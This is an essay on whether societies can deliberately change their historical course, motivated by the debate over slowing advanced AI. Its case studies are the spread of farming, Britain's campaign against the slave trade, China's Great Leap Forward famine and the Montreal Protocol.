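# Can humanity change course on purpose? The historical evidence and what it implies for advanced AI

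## What counts as deliberate course correction

Deliberate course correction is a large change in the path of a society, or of the whole world, that people aimed at in advance, made sacrifices for and brought about. Political thinkers have argued for centuries over whether it happens. The question has become practical again because governments, companies and campaigners disagree about whether anyone could slow or redirect artificial intelligence. Some think history shows that people can change course on purpose, while others think history is mostly undirected and that the apparent successes were luck or would have happened anyway.

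In *The Federalist No. I* (1787), Alexander Hamilton told New Yorkers that their vote on the new US Constitution would help decide whether societies can establish good government from "reflection and choice" or must depend on "accident and force". Twenty years earlier, the Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson had taken a sceptical view in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), where he argued that nations stumble upon institutions that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". The economist Friedrich Hayek later developed that remark into his idea of spontaneous order, which arises from many separate choices without a plan.

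*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives a blunter, modern version of the drift answer. It compares humanity, which others imagine as a ship's captain, to a "roaring stream" running down into a valley. Part of its evidence is simultaneous invention, as when Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. On this view, bans only delay what hard physical limits and economic incentives have already fixed. The three write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, and their essay ends with a recruiting notice. That is a reason to read it with some care, but it doesn't refute the argument.

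Luke Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* that people do not always take up the technology within their reach. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *Human-level AI is not inevitable* (2025) that people have shaped the forces behind technology before and can do so again. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, draws a similar lesson from the early nuclear weapons complex, biotechnology and polygraph testing. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is the most optimistic. It says humanity is "pretty good" at regulating and slowing technology, and notes that every US state even requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam. Licensing hairdressers shows that a state can impose rules, but the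 state may still be unable to change where a society is heading.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about what each side would accept as a case of deliberate course correction, and that needs to be settled before any evidence can count.

### The terms

The default path is what would probably have happened without the deliberate effort. Nobody observes this counterfactual, so people have to estimate it. The estimate may come from a model that simulates the world without the effort, a comparison with a place that made no such effort, or an argument about what the people involved had reason to do.

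Steering capacity is people's collective ability to foresee a bad path, agree on another and move to it. Agreeing is often the hard part. Suppose ten countries fish the same sea. All of them gain if they all fish less, but each gains more if it keeps fishing as before while the other nine cut back. This is a collective-action problem, and a country that does this is free riding, which means benefiting from the others' effort without contributing. A government can fine free riders within its own country, but no higher authority can fine countries. A treaty therefore has to be a self-enforcing agreement, one that each member prefers to stay in without being compelled. Members will also want verification, a way to check that others are keeping the agreement, since a country that cannot see its neighbours' catch has reason to suspect them of cheating.

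One form of course correction is technological restraint, which means not developing or using a technology that someone had a strong incentive to pursue, so declining to build something useless does not count. If restraint and agreement fail for long enough, the result may be what Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls an evolutionary future, in which competition sets a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Lock-in is a state of affairs so stable that later people cannot change it, whether or not anyone chose it. Advanced AI means AI that can do most of the work people now do, including research and administration.

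### Four tests for a case

An episode counts as deliberate course correction if it passes four tests.

1. Aim: people stated what they wanted before the outcome arrived.
2. Cost: people acted, at some cost, against the default path.
3. Counterfactual: the outcome differs from a credible counterfactual, in the direction of the aim.
4. Durability: the change lasted for decades.

The aim test is there because leaders claim credit after the event, and because almost any outcome looks intended in hindsight. The cost test excludes changes that every party would have made anyway for its own immediate profit, because nobody had to steer. The cost can be money, votes or a forgone military advantage.

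The counterfactual test is the most important and the hardest to apply. A treaty may follow a decline in a harmful practice or codify what its members were already doing, so its signing alone does not show that it changed their behavior.

To count as deliberate course correction, a change should last for decades, but it need not be permanent. No case could meet a standard of permanence, since any change might reverse next year, while a change that lasts one election cycle is too brief to count. The drift camp would dispute this standard, and Barnett and colleagues can accept a forty-year pause in some technology and still call it a mere delay. But a delay of decades can matter a great deal to those who live through it. Nor is the standard lenient, since even Assadi, whose paper is largely a warning about unchosen futures, grants that deliberate choice has shaped events at least on the scale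 of centuries.

### Three hard cases

The Moon landing, which people often cite as proof of what humanity can do when it tries, was deliberate but was not a change of course. In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to commit the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the decade was out, and in July 1969 two Americans walked on it. The aim and cost are beyond dispute. The landing itself would clearly not have happened in the 1960s without the government, because no company would have paid for it, and Drago is right that the government was building technology outside normal economic incentives. But the landings stopped in December 1972, and life on Earth continued much as it would have without them. Drago points to large side effects, including a stable early market for the integrated circuit, but nobody ran the Apollo programme for that purpose. Apollo is good evidence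 that one rich government with a frightening rival can mobilise money and talent, but it doesn't show whether the same government could have turned its society away from something profitable.

The worldwide fall in birth rates is a huge change that has lasted for decades, but it doesn't count as deliberate course correction because almost no one planned it on that scale. Women had about five children each, on average, in the 1960s and have a little over two now. Few changes of the past century will matter more for the size and age of societies. Some governments did want fewer births, and China enforced its one-child policy harshly, but fertility in Brazil fell from about six children per woman to below two without a national policy of reducing births. How much family-planning programmes contributed elsewhere is disputed. Governments that wanted more people have often been disappointed too.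 Ferguson remarked in 1767 that it was difficult to find in history any "wise or effectual establishments" designed solely to increase population. The economist Robin Hanson, interviewed in The Generalist's *Modern Meditations* (2025), discusses today's fertility decline alongside what he calls culture drift.

China's Great Leap Forward is harder to classify, because so much about it was deliberate. In 1958 the Communist Party publicly set out to industrialise the country within a few years, organising farmers into communes and diverting labour from the fields to industry. The famine that followed killed between 16.5 and 45 million people, according to the estimates collected in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015). The World Peace Foundation's *Mao's Great Leap Forward Famine in Perspective*, which uses figures well above the bottom of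 that range, ranks the famine in Sichuan province alone, with 10.3 million deaths, as the largest single famine of the last 150 years.

Meng and colleagues found that the food left in the countryside averaged almost three times what people needed to avoid mass deaths, so a general shortage cannot explain the famine. Death rates were higher in provinces that produced more food per person, a pattern that appears only in the famine years. Their explanation is the way the state took grain. It set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and aimed to leave every region roughly what its workers needed.

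In a hypothetical example, two regions of equal population each need 60 units of grain. The fertile region expects to harvest 100 and owes a quota of 40, while the poor one expects 70 and owes 10. Both harvests then fall 30 per cent short, to 70 and 49. Because the quotas stay the same, the fertile region keeps 30 and the poor one keeps 39, so the fertile region starves first. The economists estimate that this rigidity accounts for 32 to 43 per cent of the deaths, so the Great Leap's other policies and the politics of the time could account for much of the rest.

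In *Seeing Like a State*, the political scientist James C. Scott counts the Great Leap among the great human tragedies of the twentieth century, along with Soviet collectivisation and forced villagisation in Tanzania. He argues that such schemes end in full disaster only when four elements combine. First, the state makes society legible, with registers, maps and standard units that let officials see and rearrange it. Second, its planners hold a "high-modernist" ideology, an uncritical faith in the rational design of social order. Third, the state is authoritarian enough to force the design through. Fourth, civil society is too weak to resist, often after war or revolution.

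That explains why such plans go ahead. Scott argues that they fail because any plan is schematic, and a working society depends on many informal practices that no plan contains. His example is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt production by following the rules to the letter. China's grain quotas fit the argument well, because they left out what villagers knew about how much grain they had. Scott says he does not object to all planning, and he notes that where planners had to negotiate with organised citizens, the same ambitions could spur reform.

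Of the four tests, the Great Leap passes those for aim and cost. Its outcome also differed hugely from any plausible default path, but it led away from the prosperity its planners had promised. The counterfactual test therefore has to include the direction of the aim, because otherwise every catastrophe that began with a plan would count as successful steering.

### Capacity, wisdom and who does the steering

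In 1958 the Chinese state could move hundreds of millions of people into communes, but it could not find out in time what the move was doing to them. The power to compel is only one part of steering capacity, and a government can have a great deal of it while knowing very little about the effects of its policies.

A society could pass all four tests by foreseeing clearly, agreeing, acting and reaching its goal, and still be unwise because the goal was terrible. Scott observes that the administrative tools that make social welfare possible would work equally well for rounding up a minority. Deliberate steering could also harm later generations. *The Choice Transition*, an essay that discusses whether such steering might one day dominate history, quotes C. S. Lewis, who feared that an age able to make its descendants what it pleased would leave them weaker, the "patients of that power".

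According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), humanity has no defined locus of authority and no explicit objectives, and its goals emerge from the interaction of billions of people through culture, markets and competing ideas. The paper therefore treats control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and reset goals. In practice, a few states, agencies or individuals usually act, and the rest of the world consents, follows or has no say. One government ran Apollo. A handful of leaders launched the Great Leap Forward, and peasants who had no part in the decision suffered for it. The more parties a problem requires, the less such cases show about whether humanity can change course on it. For example, a task that three governments can complete among themselves is weak evidence about one that needs thirty to agree.

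### Why a list of successes misleads

We can't tell what makes campaigns succeed by studying only the famous successes, because the failures may have had the same features. Suppose that ten celebrated campaigns all had strong scientific backing. If thirty forgotten campaigns had equally strong backing and failed, then scientific backing did not guarantee success. Studying only failures creates the same kind of problem. Scott chose disasters, so we may learn from his four elements what disasters share without learning how often ambitious plans end in one.

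People write more about treaties that worked and diseases that were eradicated than about conferences that ended without an agreement, which makes successful course correction look more common than it is. But disasters that someone prevented leave little trace, as do wars that never started and technologies that nobody built, and this makes it look less common. Nobody knows how large either bias is, so we can't assume they cancel out.

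Careful people read the nuclear record very differently. *How good is humanity at coordination?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes two camps. One looks at the near misses and at reckless inventions such as the "dead hand", a Soviet system for retaliating even if the leadership was dead, and concludes that people cannot be trusted with dangerous technology. The other sees competence in the fact that no nuclear weapon has gone off in war or by accident since 1945. The post's author leans to the first camp but concedes that he would have lost a bet on the outcome. A commenter compares the problem to poker, where a single win may be luck, and calling a player good means claiming that something about the player makes winning likely next time too.

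Survivorship makes it worse, because only survivors can review the record. Another commenter gives an example that starts with even odds that people handle dangerous technology competently. If they do, there is a 70 per cent chance that everyone survives, a 20 per cent chance that only one person in twenty does, and a 10 per cent chance that nobody does. If they do not, those chances are 10, 20 and 70 per cent. Suppose we then see that everyone survived. Ordinary updating compares the 70 per cent chance of this under competence with the 10 per cent chance without it, and raises the probability of competence to 87.5 per cent. Some philosophers would instead ask what a typical survivor should expect to see. Nearly all survivors live in a world where everyone survived, about 99 per cent of them if people are competent and 91 per cent if they are not. The observation is then only weak evidence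 of competence, and raises its probability to about 52 per cent.

Which method is right is still an open question in the theory of reasoning about one's own existence. But the practical damage is limited because, as another participant in the thread pointed out, a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would have left plenty of people to record it. The absence of such disasters is therefore evidence, whatever one thinks about extinction.

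Catastrophes can be counted fairly cleanly by defining the class of events first and then counting every member of it. Jacob Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* found eleven events since 1500 that killed at least 1 per cent of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2 per cent a year. With the threshold at 10 per cent, the rate falls to about 0.2 per cent a year. Attempts to steer are harder to count, because no one keeps a register of them and the weakest attempts are the most likely to go unrecorded. The best substitutes for a register are classes that someone recorded at the start, such as all the treaties that states signed in some field, or all the diseases that health authorities formally set out to eradicate.

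## Long-run history: changes nobody chose and changes people fought for

Nobody recorded what people were trying to do during the oldest and largest changes in human life, yet much of the debate about whether humanity can change course still relies on them. People who think humanity drifts usually start with the rise of farming, and people who think it can steer often answer with Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade.

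### The rise of farming

A little over 10,000 years ago, people in south-west Asia began to live mainly on crops they had sown. People in China, New Guinea, Mexico and the Andes took up farming independently, with different plants. By a few centuries ago, hunter-gatherers held only a small part of the world's good land.

Assadi explains the change by competition for territory. Farming produces more food per acre than foraging. Suppose a valley can feed 100 foragers or 1,000 farmers. If a quarter of each group can fight, the farmers have 250 fighters and the foragers have 25. Farmers also stay in one place, so mothers don't have to carry small children from camp to camp and can have the next baby sooner. When the valley fills up, some of the farmers' children look for land in the next one. The foragers there can fight and probably lose, move to poorer land, or start farming themselves. In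 each case, farmers end up with more of the land, and after thousands of years nearly everyone farms.

Farming could spread without anyone wanting a world of farmers. A family that sowed some grain after a bad year was making a sensible decision about its own food. Stone Age people could not have made the decision together, because no community could reach most of the others, let alone hold them to an agreement. Ancient DNA supports the idea that farmers displaced foragers, at least in Europe, where the first farmers descended mostly from migrants from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, rather than from local foragers.

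Much of the case for drift rests on the claim that farming made life worse. Jared Diamond made it famous in a 1987 essay in which he called agriculture the worst mistake in the history of the human race. One of his examples was Dickson Mounds in Illinois, where archaeologists compared skeletons from before and after people took up intensive maize farming. The farmers had nearly 50 per cent more enamel defects, a sign of malnutrition in childhood. Signs of anaemia were four times as common, and bone damage that suggests infection was three times as common. In Greece and Turkey, men's average height fell from about 5 feet 9 inches at the end of the last ice age to 5 feet 3 inches by 3000 BC. In a 1995 review of the skeletal research, which Assadi cites, Clark Spencer Larsen described worsening health in many regions.

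Skeletons from before and after the arrival of farming are hard to compare. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in *The Osteological Paradox* (1992) that a cemetery is a sample of the dead. Bone takes time to react to disease, so an infection that kills within a week leaves no mark on the skeleton, while one that a person survives for years leaves scars. More scars after the arrival of farming could therefore mean more sickness, or more people strong enough to live with sickness. A growing population also has more children and so more child burials, which lowers the average age at death in the cemetery even if life expectancy has not changed.

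Height avoids some of these problems, but incoming farmers may have been shorter simply because of their genes. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues (2022) therefore compared the bones of 167 ancient Europeans with the heights predicted by their own DNA. The early farmers were about 4 centimetres shorter than expected, relative to the foragers before them. That is fairly good evidence of worse childhood health in Europe. The pattern is not universal, though. In prehistoric South-East Asia, Nancy Tayles and colleagues found no clear rise in tooth decay as people came to depend on rice.

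Assadi's phrase "almost no one would have chosen" suggests that the drift argument depends a good deal on farming having been a change for the worse. But when pressed on the definition in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, he said that he mainly cares whether anyone was in a position to choose. If farming turned out to be better, it would be a happy result that no one had picked. He also means choice beforehand. People raised in a farming village may well approve of farming, and future beings whom competition had shaped to love work would approve of working, but their approval would not show that anyone had decided on that future. I think this version of the claim is more defensible but less alarming, since an unchosen change need not be a bad one.

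### When competition decides

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe named the general mechanism military–economic adaptationism. Critics of technological determinism, the view that technology dictates the shape of society, say that a new technology only opens a door. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that military and economic competition then "forces us through". A group may ignore a new tool until another group gains an advantage from it, but then it must adopt the tool or lose resources to that group. Japan's rulers, for example, kept most foreigners out for over two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. Within a generation the country had railways and a conscript army.

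Dafoe leaves room for choice. In his account both sides can be right, depending mainly on the scale at which they look. Someone who studies how one city adopted electric light will find arguments, accidents and decisions, while someone who compares continents over a thousand years will mostly find that the societies with more food and better weapons survived. The physicist Tom Murphy does not make this distinction. In Do the Math's *The Ride of Our Lives*, he compares humanity's path to an amusement park ride with an ornamental steering wheel, and argues that any development that brings a short-term advantage must win.

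Murphy's "must" is too strong, and Assadi's own argument is more careful. It runs as follows:

1. Where actors compete without restraint, the practices that win will spread, whether or not people want the result.
2. Only a world government, strong coordination among many actors, or a strong advantage of defence over attack could stop this.
3. So anyone who is very confident that humanity will choose its future must be very confident that at least one of those conditions will hold.

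A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. The largest political units have grown over time, from bands of relatives to superpowers, so a single state might be the next step, though no state has ever ruled the whole world. Assadi thinks conquest is possible if growth accelerates unevenly. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, and a similar jump could take a country that already has 15 per cent to something like 95. Even that share might not be enough to conquer countries with nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed North Korea has about a twentieth of South Korea's output but far more than a twentieth of its political weight.

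A good small example of coordination without a ruler comes from Alanya, a Turkish fishing town that the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences, divided the sea into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, so that everyone had a turn at the good places. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. States find this harder, partly because they hide their strengths from one another and partly because they cannot guarantee that they will keep an agreement later. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 per cent chance of winning a war and divide some disputed land accordingly, the weaker country still has to worry that its neighbour, now richer, will come back for the rest.

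Assadi considers technical remedies, such as deposits that a country forfeits if it breaks its word. As a reason for caution, he cites a 2015 programming contest that asked entrants to write disarmament-inspection software that looked sound but was secretly rigged. The winning program could accept an object containing very little nuclear material as a real warhead, which would let a country claim credit for dismantling fakes.

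A society with a strong enough defence can ignore its competitors. Foragers in the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life while farmers took over the mainland, because the farmers had no ships that could reach them. This protection depended on other people's technology, and the foragers lost most of it when shipbuilding improved.

Assadi turns these conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future:

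P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

These numbers are invented, and Assadi endorses no particular estimate. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7, the bound is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336, or about 34 per cent. This assumes humanity neither dies out nor loses power to uncontrolled AI first. If there is a 10 per cent chance that either happens, the bound becomes 0.336 × 0.9, or about 30 per cent. To get the original bound below 5 per cent by changing only the first probability, someone would have to be about 88 per cent sure of a world government.

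The second probability is conditional, so it should describe a world in which the first condition has already failed. The distrust that prevents a world government probably also prevents strong treaties. Raising the second probability from 0.6 to 0.9 for that reason lifts the bound from 34 to 50 per cent.

The multiplication is correct, but the bound holds only if competition is certain to decide the future when all three conditions fail, and Assadi gives evidence that it isn't certain. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and using more of it would probably make those countries more competitive. Constitutions and religions have for centuries kept features that give them no obvious advantage. If competition had only a 70 per cent chance of deciding the future when all three conditions fail, the bound would fall from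 34 per cent to about 24 per cent.

Assadi answers that the present slack may not last. People can afford unprofitable choices because incomes are far above subsistence, but growth must slow if there is a best possible way of doing most things, and population could then catch up with output. Technology also now changes too fast for competition to weed out the institutions that suit it badly. These arguments are plausible, but they concern a very distant future, and in the interview Assadi said he was unsure about the population step. He also says he leaves out a separate obstacle, lack of knowledge. A world government that knew as little about the effects of its orders as China's did in 1958 could stop competition and still not get the future it had chosen.

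### Drift from too little competition

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the modern world has too little competition between cultures. In *Our Big Oops*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he attributes human success to natural selection acting on behaviour that people copy from one another. Selection needs variety, some pressure that removes failures, and enough speed to keep ahead of changes in the surroundings and in the cultures themselves. He argues that these conditions held three hundred years ago, when the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. When one went wrong, famine or war destroyed it and its neighbours took the land.

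Now the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, elites everywhere share much the same culture, and cultures rarely die. Firms and technologies still fail quickly, so they keep improving. But Hanson expects that norms individuals cannot easily vary, such as those about marriage and children, have been drifting away from what would keep a society going.

Fertility is Hanson's best evidence, because a culture that does not replace its members will shrink unless it recruits others. His other examples, such as overspending on education and too much regulation, rest largely on his own judgement of what is maladaptive. His forecast that fertile, insular groups such as the Amish would dominate the world within a few centuries is simple arithmetic, since a group of 400,000 that doubles every twenty years passes 6 billion in 280 years. But the group would have to keep both its birth rate and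 its young people throughout, and his precedent, the early Christians, grew largely by conversion.

Robin Hanson has changed his emphasis on whether people could deliberately escape cultural drift. His April 2025 Overcoming Bias post *Can Humanity Choose Its Future?* opens with the old dream among futurists that humanity would come together and decide its fate. Within days, he wrote in another post that most possible cures for drift would leave people little conscious collective control. Later, in *A Governance Innovation Crisis*, he distinguished "dumb" evolution, which works by variety and selection, from "managed" evolution, in which a culture deliberately pursues a goal. He wrote that the obstacle to managing evolution is that no one has a proven and competent way of governing.

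By July 2026 Hanson had come to see deliberate steering of culture as the most promising fix. It would require learning how to manage cultures, building far more capable governments, and persuading people to value the long-run survival of their group, which he thinks is the hardest part. One commenter objected that a modern society cannot easily decide who should steer or what counts as adaptation. The plan is also odd because people would choose how to steer, but the goal would still be whatever survives competition.

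Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, questions in *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI* whether humanity has ever had the control over its future that many people fear it will lose. No one decided that farming would spread, that states would grow or that slavery would become common. He thinks no generation gets to choose the future while competition or random drift is strong. That does not make the present safe, because people can still lose influence over their own lives. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen as AI replaces people step by step. Humanity may also have a rare chance to gain control for the first time, and miss it.

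In the discussion that followed, Garfinkel guessed that without technological and economic change, the difference between the average society of 10,000 BC and that of AD 1000 would have been less than half as large. He allowed that some people, such as the early Christians, have had lasting influence. Another participant pointed to vegetarianism, which has been far more common in India than in China for centuries, even where climate and crops are similar. Garfinkel accepted the example but still thinks technology matters more over very long periods. His estimate is, as he says, an intuition, and even if it is right, beliefs and choices might explain a large part of the difference.

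### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Before 1807, British ships carried about three million Africans into slavery. In 1787 twelve men, nine of them Quakers, formed a committee in London to end the British trade. They left slavery itself for later because it would be harder to end. Thomas Clarkson collected evidence from sailors, but the House of Commons rejected William Wilberforce's bill to ban the trade by 163 votes to 88 in 1791. Supporters sent Parliament more than 500 petitions in 1792, and many households gave up West Indian sugar. The Commons passed the ban by 283 to 16 in 1807. In 1833 Parliament voted to free about 800,000 enslaved people in the colonies. It paid their owners £20 million in compensation and paid the freed people nothing.

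Britain's 1807 ban did not end the Atlantic slave trade, because other countries' ships took over. About a quarter of the 12.5 million Africans whom slavers shipped across the Atlantic left after 1807. The Royal Navy patrolled the African coast for decades, seizing some 1,600 ships and freeing about 150,000 people, perhaps one in twenty of those shipped in that period. Closing the markets worked better. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to seize slave ships, and Brazil passed its own ban that year. More than 50,000 captives had landed there in 1849, and about 3,000 did in 1851. Historians disagree about how much credit Brazilian politicians deserve, since they had their own reasons to act, but it is hard to believe the trade would have collapsed just then without the warships. The last significant route, to Cuba, closed in 1867.

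Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimated that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 per cent of its national income a year for sixty years, and that Britain lost some 5,000 lives. The annual cost was more than twice the 0.7 per cent that the United Nations asks rich countries to give in aid. The estimate includes the patrols, the business that British planters and merchants lost to rivals who could still buy slaves, and the higher price that British consumers paid for sugar.

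Kaufmann and Pape found little sign that a general concern for humanity had driven the policy. The most committed abolitionists were religious Dissenters (Protestants outside the Church of England) and Evangelicals inside it. These groups saw slavery as one symptom of a corrupt governing class at home and wanted to purify their own society. Because Parliament was closely divided, governments of either party needed their votes and acted against the slave trade to win them. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", after logrolling, the practice of trading votes.

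Eric Williams, a historian who later became prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, had disagreed in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that slavery had helped to finance British industry and had then outlived its use. In his account, the British sugar islands were in decline after American independence, and manufacturers wanted free trade rather than a protected market for planters. If Williams is right, the campaign fails the cost test because Britain gave up something that was already losing its value, and the speeches against slavery seem to have accompanied the decline of an old economic sector.

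Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) disputed the premise that the West Indies were in decline. It used trade statistics to show that their share of British overseas trade was at least as large around 1807 as before the American Revolution. Britain had also just conquered new sugar land that planters were eager to fill with slaves. Drescher concluded that abolition was economic suicide for a thriving business. Later historians have revived part of Williams's case. David Ryden, for example, stresses a glut of sugar in the years just before the ban, which made some limit on new slaves easier to accept. Abolitionists also exploited the war with France. In 1806 they got Parliament to stop British traders from supplying slaves to enemy colonies, as a war measure, which removed a large part of the slave trade before the main vote.

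Drescher's figures seem to me to refute the claim that the ban paid for itself, though sugar prices and the war probably influenced its timing. The same dispute affects Kaufmann and Pape's estimate of 1.8 per cent. Much of that is income the sugar colonies would have earned if planters could have kept buying slaves, so the estimate should be lower if the islands would have declined anyway. The naval deaths and the £20 million do not depend on whether they would have declined.

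Christopher Leslie Brown argues in *Moral Capital* (2006) that British abolition was not obviously coming, so the campaign for it may have done more than speed it up. Plenty of people in Britain had thought slavery wrong for decades without acting against it. The American Revolution changed that, because colonists demanded liberty while owning slaves and British officials mocked them for it, which made slavery a test of each side's virtue. Losing the war gave the British a reason to look for a cause that would restore their moral standing. If the colonies had stayed in the empire, American and Caribbean slaveholders together would have been a much stronger lobby against any ban.

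The philosopher William MacAskill builds on Brown's work in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He asks whether abolition was like electricity, which would have spread more or less inevitably once discovered, or like the necktie, which spread around the world but could easily not have. He leans towards the necktie. The Netherlands was rich and commercial but never had a mass movement against slavery. Industry did not make forced labour obsolete either, since Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used it on an enormous scale in the twentieth century. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill holds that some actions can, at least in principle, have lasting and predictable effects on the long-run future, although he presents his list of candidates as ideas that still need proper vetting.

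Some other country might have led the way on abolition if Britain had not. Denmark legislated against its slave trade in 1792, and the United States banned imports from 1808. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue rose in 1791, defeated Napoleon's army and founded Haiti in 1804. So many changes in so short a time suggest a common cause, such as the spread of new ideas about rights. But these events were not independent. Quakers on both sides of the Atlantic corresponded, and French revolutionaries and British abolitionists read each other's pamphlets. Nobody can say how long slavery would have lasted without the London committee. Given how profitable it still was in Brazil, Cuba and the American South in 1850, a delay of several decades seems quite possible to me, and that would have meant millions more people in slavery.

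### One world, few repetitions

Societies in Mexico and Peru had no contact with Eurasia, yet after they took up farming they too developed cities, kings, priests and armies. When the same sequence appears in places that could not copy each other, it probably does not depend on what particular people decided. This is the best evidence for Dafoe's claim about large scales. Abolition happened in one connected world, so historians have no comparable set of separate cases. They have to argue about its causes from the order of events and the economics of the sugar trade, and any precise probability that it would have happened anyway would be a guess.

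Both cases also differ greatly from the situation of modern states. Early farmers could not make agreements with people on other continents, and Assadi accepts that this limits what we can predict about our own future from their fate. Britain could act largely alone because after 1815 it had the strongest navy in the world and could send warships into the harbours of countries that refused. Its campaign is good evidence that a determined minority can turn a powerful state against its own commercial interest, but much weaker evidence about rivals of similar strength, which cannot coerce one another this way.

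## The ozone treaty

Britain had used its navy against the slave trade, but no country could force the others to stop making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The United States, the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union all made them, so they had to agree.

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. Most of it lies in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where it absorbs most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and harms crops. The main threat to it came from chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which chemists at General Motors developed around 1930 as coolants for refrigerators. CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, and manufacturers soon also used them in spray cans, foams and cleaning fluids for electronics.

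### From a warning to a treaty

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a short paper in *Nature* about where CFCs go after they escape. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each chlorine atom then attacks ozone in two steps:

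Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second step unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. CFCs also last for decades, so most of the damage from a can of hairspray sold in 1974 would come long after the can was empty. Ozone would recover slowly even if everyone stopped using CFCs at once.

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans. The federal government banned CFCs in most of them from 1978. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and other propellants were cheap. Canada, Sweden and Norway passed similar bans, while the European Community settled for a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use. The pressure to act then eased as estimates of the damage fell. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about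 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 its estimate was 2 to 4 per cent. Meanwhile the world was using more CFCs for cooling, foam and solvents.

In March 1985 twenty countries signed the Vienna Convention, which committed them to research and cooperation but not to any cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals. Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone levels above their station at Halley Bay had fallen from about 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. At ground-level pressure, 300 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer 3 millimetres thick. No model had predicted this loss. Scientists later worked out that ice clouds in the very cold Antarctic stratosphere turn chlorine into a reactive form, which destroys ozone when the sun returns in spring.

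Governments agreed to cut CFCs before anyone had shown that these chemicals caused the ozone hole. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, made this point in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991), and the dates support him. The aircraft measurements that tied the hole to chlorine came out two weeks after the treaty was signed. Benedick also wrote that the negotiators set the hole aside because scientists could not yet explain it. Many accounts instead credit the hole with bringing about the treaty. It certainly alarmed the public, and Benedick had some reason to stress diplomacy over luck.

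Governments agreed only after a long argument. The United States wanted to phase out nearly all CFCs, partly because environmental lawyers had sued the government to force it to regulate them and Congress was considering acting without other countries. The European Community, whose companies exported a lot of CFCs, wanted only a cap. On 16 September 1987, in Montreal, 24 countries and the Community signed a compromise to cut CFCs by half. The Montreal Protocol easily passes the aim test, since its preamble states the goal of eventually eliminating the chemicals.

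### How the treaty works

The first schedule was modest. Rich countries would freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from 1993 and 50 per cent from 1998. They would also freeze their use of halons, the bromine compounds in some fire extinguishers. The members then tightened the schedule repeatedly.

| Meeting | Main decision |
|---|---|
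| London, 1990 | Rich countries to end CFCs and halons by 2000; a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Rich countries to end halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996; first limits on HCFCs, the milder interim substitutes |
| Montreal, 2007 | Faster end to HCFCs, by about 2020 in rich countries and 2030 in poorer ones |
| Kigali, 2016 | Cuts of 80 to 85 per cent in HFCs, which do not harm ozone but are strong greenhouse gases |

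The treaty limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Officials can count what leaves a few factories and crosses a border far more easily than leaks from millions of refrigerators. The treaty also weights each gas by the damage it does to the ozone layer. A tonne of CFC-11 counts as one tonne and a tonne of CFC-115 as 0.6, and a country may cut whichever gases it can most easily do without. This mattered to Japan, whose electronics firms relied on CFC-113 as a cleaning fluid.

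Members can speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers by making an "adjustment". They try for consensus, but if they fail, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most poorer members can bind everyone, usually within six months and without ratification by any parliament. They have never needed to vote. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members could agree to a weak first step in 1987 without being stuck with it, because the next meeting could strengthen it by adjustment within months.

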